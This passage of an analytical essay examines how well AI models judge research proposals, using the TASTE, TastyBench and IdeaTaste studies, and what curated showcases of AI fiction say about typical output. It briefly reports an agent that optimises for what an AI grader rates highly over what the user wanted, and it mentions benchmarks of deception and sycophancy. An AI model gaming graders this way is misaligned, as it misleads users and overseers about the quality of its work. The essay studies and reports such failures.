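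The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so this is only two standard errors above guessing. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some of them in as many as ten pairs. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, the best would still have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 may have some real skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

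The other 18 models scored within two standard errors of guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The results give little reason to trust any of these models to choose among research proposals.

Models may do even worse at best-of-n selection, which compares several answers to the same question. Only 18 of the 92 pairs made this kind of comparison. Fable 5 judged 69% of the other 74 pairs correctly, which implies that it judged only about a quarter of the 18 correctly. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. With so few pairs, both findings need more testing.

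How the team produced the proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and the team then ran several rounds of best-of-n selection, with the same model as grader, before people saw any. This probably removed many proposals that a model could recognise as weak. A model choosing among unselected proposals might do better than 60%, though the choices would be easier.

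Collecting human judgements on all 135 proposals took 90 hours of expert work. For each set of 15, four researchers spent 90 minutes reading and another hour in discussion. This yielded 92 usable pairs. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 600 pairs, or almost 600 hours at the same rate. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

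More time would not remove every disagreement. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which careful reading could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which only running the experiment could settle. Another 21% came from weighing importance, practicality and novelty differently.

### Waiting for the outcome

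Researchers can wait for outcomes instead of relying on opinions. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks 38 reinforcement learning papers by citations per month over their first 15 months, then compares that ranking with a model's preferences. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. The papers also all had at least 20 citations, so the test leaves out most of the failures a judge would need to recognise.

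*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions researchers took but did much worse on specific approaches. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates a research community, which isn't quite the same as good judgement, because an excellent idea that nobody else had in 2026 would get a low score.

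Such delays seriously hinder training. If each round of selection takes 15 months to score, three rounds take almost four years. Developers can train on past decisions whose results are already known, but those records mostly cover work people chose to carry out and contain little information about the proposals they rejected.

Judgement may also improve unevenly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research plans with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Standard rules about evidence can help a judge find flaws in a design, but the value of a question depends more on what the study eventually finds and who uses the findings.

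### When research has a score

Models do much better when an experiment can measure success quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce each problem while largely preserving a model's general abilities. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted.

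Both studies concern AI safety research and appeared in the same month, but TASTE requires a judgement before anyone has run the experiment. The agents in the second study could try several ideas, look at the scores and keep what worked, so they didn't have to know in advance which was best. Their success therefore provides little evidence about whether they could choose well among projects that take months and have no agreed measure of success.

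An agent can also earn a high score without doing what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's assessment, but it fits the earlier evidence on over-optimisation. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by testing the methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for.

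Sherburn's agents also had the advantage of quick feedback, and someone else had chosen the problem for them, so their success doesn't show that they could do the whole job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen concludes from early results on another benchmark, InnovationEval, that AI can't yet automate AI research and development.

### Uncheckable tasks or poor attempts?

A task may look impossible to check only because current models do it badly. In 2026, a researcher at MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme, illustrated this by having 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each make three attempts to reproduce a 2018 experiment by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In that experiment, two automated debaters take turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A small neural network then identifies the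 digit from only those pixels.

The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. The count rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, but almost no attempt before GPT-5 produced a correct program. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

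Compounding can make steady progress look sudden. If a model meets each of the 14 requirements 80% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in only 4% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it succeeds 49% of the time. Someone who recorded only complete successes would have missed most of the improvement.

The researcher also argues that in 2023 the task would have seemed unsuitable for training with automatic checks, because the attempts were too far from correct for a check to separate better ones from worse ones. This seems slightly at odds with the finding that the count was already rising. Both can be true if the list could distinguish one generation of models from the next but couldn't distinguish between several attempts by the same model. Selection and training require the latter. Three attempts per model are too few to establish whether this explanation is right.

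The example is also a single task that suits the argument. The original experiment was already public, so the researcher knew what a correct program had to do and could write the 14 requirements in advance. No such list exists for choosing a promising research question, and models given the researchers' rubric still did not come close to human performance on TASTE. The example shows that pass-or-fail results can hide years of progress on a task with a known solution, but it is much weaker evidence of similar hidden progress in research judgement. Newer models did not consistently do better on TASTE, though a test with 92 pairs could easily miss a slow improvement.

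## What does a published showcase say about median quality, now and later?

A showcase is a set of outputs people chose to publish, usually without the rejected ones. A good sample shows that the model can produce such work with that prompt and that curator, but not how many samples the curator discarded, how well the curator chose, or what the model's typical output is like. The same excellent story could be a strong model's first attempt, or the best of 30 attempts by a weaker model whose typical story is two standard deviations worse.

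Some selection is unintentional. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a 2020 post about casual experiments with the model, describes how users can introduce it by retrying until they like a reply, sharing the interesting ones, and upvoting and resharing the best of what others have posted. Suppose 1,000 people each post their first story and only the most popular one reaches a wide audience. Readers then see something like the best of 1,000, even though its author could truthfully say they drew only one sample. A commenter replied that critics create the opposite bias because they like to share bad samples.

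### How much does a person supply?

Gwern Branwen's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025) estimates, in bits, how much a person contributes to a carefully made AI image. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one image out of four supplies at most two bits, and picking one out of n at most log₂ n. Branwen's example is a picture of an eye in a jar, made with the image generator Midjourney.

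| What Branwen supplied | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, from over 9,000 earlier ratings of images | 13 |
| A style reference, one of perhaps 1,000 | 9 |
| A text prompt of about 40 characters | 20 |
| Selection, in 5 to 10 rounds of choosing one image from four | 20 |
| Editing about a ninth of the image | 2.1 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
| Total | about 65 |

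These are rough upper limits, because people's choices are partly predictable. Selection accounts for less than a third of the total, so someone who knew only how many images Branwen had rejected would miss most of the human contribution. A blogger who takes the first result from a prompt of one to three words supplies fewer than 10 bits. Branwen guessed that supplying about six times as much information as the blogger took closer to 100 times the effort.

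### Defects and private purposes

Some of a curator's bits only remove defects. Branwen estimated that selecting, editing and enlarging the image wasted about 25 bits, and many of the rejected images were malformed or incoherent. Avoiding badly mangled hands, for example, took 0.25 bits, equivalent to discarding about one image in six. A model that draws hands properly removes the need for this selection, so its first image can match one that a person previously had to search for.

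Other bits express a purpose that the model can't infer. Branwen wanted the eye in the jar to accompany the phrase "The Great Work goes on" and to recall a villain from the series *Fullmetal Alchemist* that escapes from its jar. He meant this as an analogy for AI researchers building a brain in a jar. A better model might capture all these ideas, but it couldn't infer that Branwen wanted to combine them in this picture.

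The two kinds of bits can be hard to separate. Branwen wanted another illustration to suggest that Gene Wolfe's short story "Suzanne Delage" is secretly about vampires. It would show children skating near a New England church at sunset, in the style of a German Expressionist print. Most samples failed because Midjourney was bad at following such complicated instructions. A later model might draw the scene on its first attempt if someone described it, but would be unlikely to produce it from the story's title alone.

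A showcase therefore predicts later models' output better when they get the same instructions than when they get a bare request. Developers can narrow this difference by giving models more context. Branwen's personalisation took no further effort once the ratings existed, and a model that could read all of Branwen's writing might infer more of what Branwen wanted.

### When the best and the typical sample move apart

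Even with the same prompt and judge, a model's best and typical samples don't have to improve together. Suppose the quality of an earlier model's samples follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a perfect judge picks the best of 20 samples, the chosen sample's quality averages 1.87. The table compares this model with two possible successors. Its last column gives the screening ratio for a curator who wants samples with quality above 1.5.

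| Model | Median | Spread | Best of 20 | Samples per one above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0 | 1 | 1.87 | 15 |
| Later, narrower | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.42 | 44 |
| Later, more varied | 0 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 8 |

The narrower model's typical sample is better than the earlier model's, but someone who saw only the best of 20 would think the model had got worse. They would also see the more varied model as a clear advance, although its typical sample is no better than before. The narrower model is better than the earlier one for a user who draws one or two samples, but worse for a user who can choose from three or more. Neither successor's typical sample comes close to the earlier model's best of 20.

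### Does training narrow the range?

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw text predictor, or base model, into an assistant. Its effect often resembles the change to the narrower model in the table. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and drew 16 stories from each version for every prompt. By one measure, the base model's 16 stories were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while those from two fully trained versions were as varied as about 2.6. A related measure of differences in meaning fell by 63%. Yet a language-model judge preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

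Other versions received only reinforcement learning, with no reward for creative writing. They kept almost all of the base model's variety, but their stories beat the base model's in only about half of the comparisons.

However, stories can differ in meaning but not in quality, as when twenty stories about different people are equally dull. Training may also remove mostly bad stories. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was among correct answers. The share was 83% on a test of following instructions but under 10% on one set of programming problems. They could not make this estimate for stories, so the effect on a model's best fiction is unknown.

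Narrowing can also get worse as models grow. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models from two families write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but variety generally fell with size among the versions trained to follow instructions. Asking for several different stories at once increased variety, but not to the base models' level.

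Much of the loss can be avoided. Springer and colleagues also pretrained models on documents with short descriptions of their content attached. Post-training then taught the models how to respond once they had a description, without changing which descriptions they tended to produce. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety.

Individual stories may also become more predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that human story continuations had two to four times as much entropy, a measure of unpredictability, as models' continuations. The difference grew with post-training and correlated strongly with writing quality.

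A reader who sees one story can't tell that the next ten would be similar. Branwen argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that this lack of variety persists partly because a model's default output looks better after post-training, while the loss of variety is visible only across many samples. In *AI #176 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a reader who admired Claude Fable's first story and then noticed that the model kept writing similar ones. Mowshowitz adds that most human authors do this too.

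### The story about AI and grief

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story by an unreleased model that he described as good at creative writing. Mowshowitz's *They Took MY Job?* reproduces the post, including the prompt, "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." The narrator is a chatbot that a woman called Mila talks to about losing her partner, Kai. The story is 1,172 words long, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*.

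Altman wrote that this was the first time AI writing had really struck him, so the story was unusual among the AI writing he had seen. But he didn't say how many stories the model wrote, whether anyone tried other prompts, or who chose this one. By Branwen's method, the 69-character prompt supplied at most 35 bits, and choosing the best of 1,000 stories would have added at most 10. Even heavy selection would therefore have left most of the story's details to the model.

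Reviewers disagreed about the story. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just wrote the most beautiful short story* admired it, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Thinks This ChatGPT Short Story Is Beautiful* called the writing awful. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* (2025), Justis Mills, a former editor of very short fiction, found the obvious choice at every level, from the concept to the metaphors, and thought the story was much like those by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

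Because Altman published the prompt, other people could try it. A commenter on Mills's blog gave it to R1 and reported getting nearly the same story. In *hydrogen jukeboxes*, the blogger nostalgebraist listed mannerisms that appeared in samples from both models. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026) calls one of the models' shared habits the "eyeball kick", a flashy phrase meant to impress the reader immediately.

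This suggests that the story's style was common among models trained for creative writing at the time. OpenAI's model may often have written stories like this one, even if Altman or his colleagues rejected many samples. The showcase would then be more representative than a sceptic might expect, but a single attempt with another company's model is weak evidence.

Branwen objected that Mills had tested R1 unfairly by using a simple prompt. A magazine chooses its stories from hundreds or thousands of submissions, which writers have usually revised. Branwen thought a fair comparison would give the model examples, have it plan and revise, and then take the best of 100 such sessions. This is a good point about comparing AI stories with published ones, since a magazine is also a showcase. But the best of 100 sessions would be little guide to the story an ordinary user gets.

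### Ordinary fiction since then

It is hard to check whether the story previewed what its model's successors would write, because OpenAI did not release the model under a name that would identify it. An August 2025 introduction to Purohit's *Can AI Write Creatively?* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the model was GPT-5 or a model that was never released. The evidence on later models in general is mixed.

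Mills became more favourable to AI fiction within three months. *OK AI Can Write Pretty Good Fiction Now* (2025) presents a very short story by Claude 4 Opus that Mills thought a decent literary review might accept. Mills first asked for subtlety and warned against clichés, then, when the result was only okay, asked for a sparer and happier story. The published story was a revised attempt guided by an editor's taste, and Mills expected that 50 such stories would feel repetitive. Kaj Sotala, whose work with Claude had helped to change Mills's mind, typically exchanges 10 to 20 messages with Claude about characters and other plans before it writes any prose.

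OpenAI's record on writing quality is uneven. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) lists writing as one of three common uses in which the model had improved. But a user quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* found the released version worse at creative writing than an early version. In January 2026, Altman said of GPT-5.2's writing, "I think we just screwed that up." According to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026), users had complained that its prose was harder to read than earlier models' prose. OpenAI had chosen to focus on technical abilities. Altman hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, which had come out before the showcase story.

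Ten months after the showcase, OpenAI's new model wrote worse than an older one, according to the company's chief executive. A good selected story shows what a model can do, but whether it typically writes that well also depends on the developer's priorities. Fiction was not prominent in OpenAI's September 2026 announcements. *GPT-6 Astra* opens with a list of strengths that includes software, science and professional work but not fiction, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* doesn't list creative writing among the improvements. These omissions don't show that the models' fiction had failed to improve.

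Fiction by Anthropic's models has had some favourable reviews in 2026. The fiction writer Tomas Bjartur informally tests models by giving them all of Bjartur's own stories and asking for a new one. In *Experiments With Opus 4.6's Fiction*, Bjartur found the result significantly better than an earlier one by Sonnet 4.5, although it was again set in therapy. *Experiments With Fable's Fiction* repeats the test with Claude Fable, which wrote about a man whose job is to complain to the AI that runs the world. One reader thought light editing could put the story in the top 10% of fiction on the site. Another found no conflict or memorable characters, and a third thought Fable was a step back from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw giant mistakes in Fable's fiction and plots but still considered it a big step up.

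Bjartur's test comes closest to tracking typical output from one model to the next, because the procedure stays much the same. But it produces one published story per model, Bjartur's collection has grown between tests, and readers know an AI wrote the story.

Research from 2026 is also mixed. *Fabula* notes that people have judged models' fiction inferior to human writing when the model had no examples to follow, though newer models seem to be improving. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on separate features of storytelling. Both did well on clarity and local consistency but relatively poorly on giving background information only when a scene needs it. The paper compares them with a model of its own, so there was some incentive to find weaknesses.

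Typical AI fiction has probably improved since March 2025, but not with every release. None of these sources compares a later model's unselected stories with Altman's showcase in a blind test.

### What a showcase needs to disclose

A reader needs much more than an impressive story and its prompt to make a forecast. The table lists the most useful disclosures and whether Altman's post included them.

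| Disclosure | What readers can learn from it | In Altman's post? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, settings, reference material and abandoned prompts | How to draw more samples in the same way | Prompt only |
| Number of samples drawn | How rare the chosen one may be | No |
| Who chose, and by what standard | What the selection favoured | No |
| Edits | Which words came from a person | Presented as the model's text |
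| Random samples from the same batch | Typical quality and repetition | No |
| Blind ratings of chosen and random samples | How far apart they are | No |
| The same ratings for the next model | Whether typical quality has caught up | Not yet possible |

Some early GPT-3 users tried to follow such rules. In the discussion of *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one said they marked where they had retried, summarised the range of outputs and included some failures. Another suggested that software should save rejected replies and let users share their settings. The first user added that reading a failure rate doesn't have the same effect as seeing the failures, which is a good reason to publish random samples as well as the number drawn.

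The people who rate the samples should not be the ones who chose the showcase, because a curator's favourite is likely to be a story that the curator overrates. Raters should also see the old chosen samples, the old random ones and the new model's random ones mixed together, since standards can change over time. The results would then show how much of the difference the new model has closed:

share closed = (new typical rating − old typical rating) / (old chosen rating − old typical rating).

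In the earlier example, the narrower successor closes 0.3/1.87, or 16%, of the gap, and the more varied one closes none of it. Closing 100% would mean that selected quality had become typical. With 20 random stories from each model, the standard error of the difference between the earlier model's average and the narrower successor's would be about 0.26, almost as large as the improvement of 0.3. With 200 stories from each, it would fall to about 0.08.
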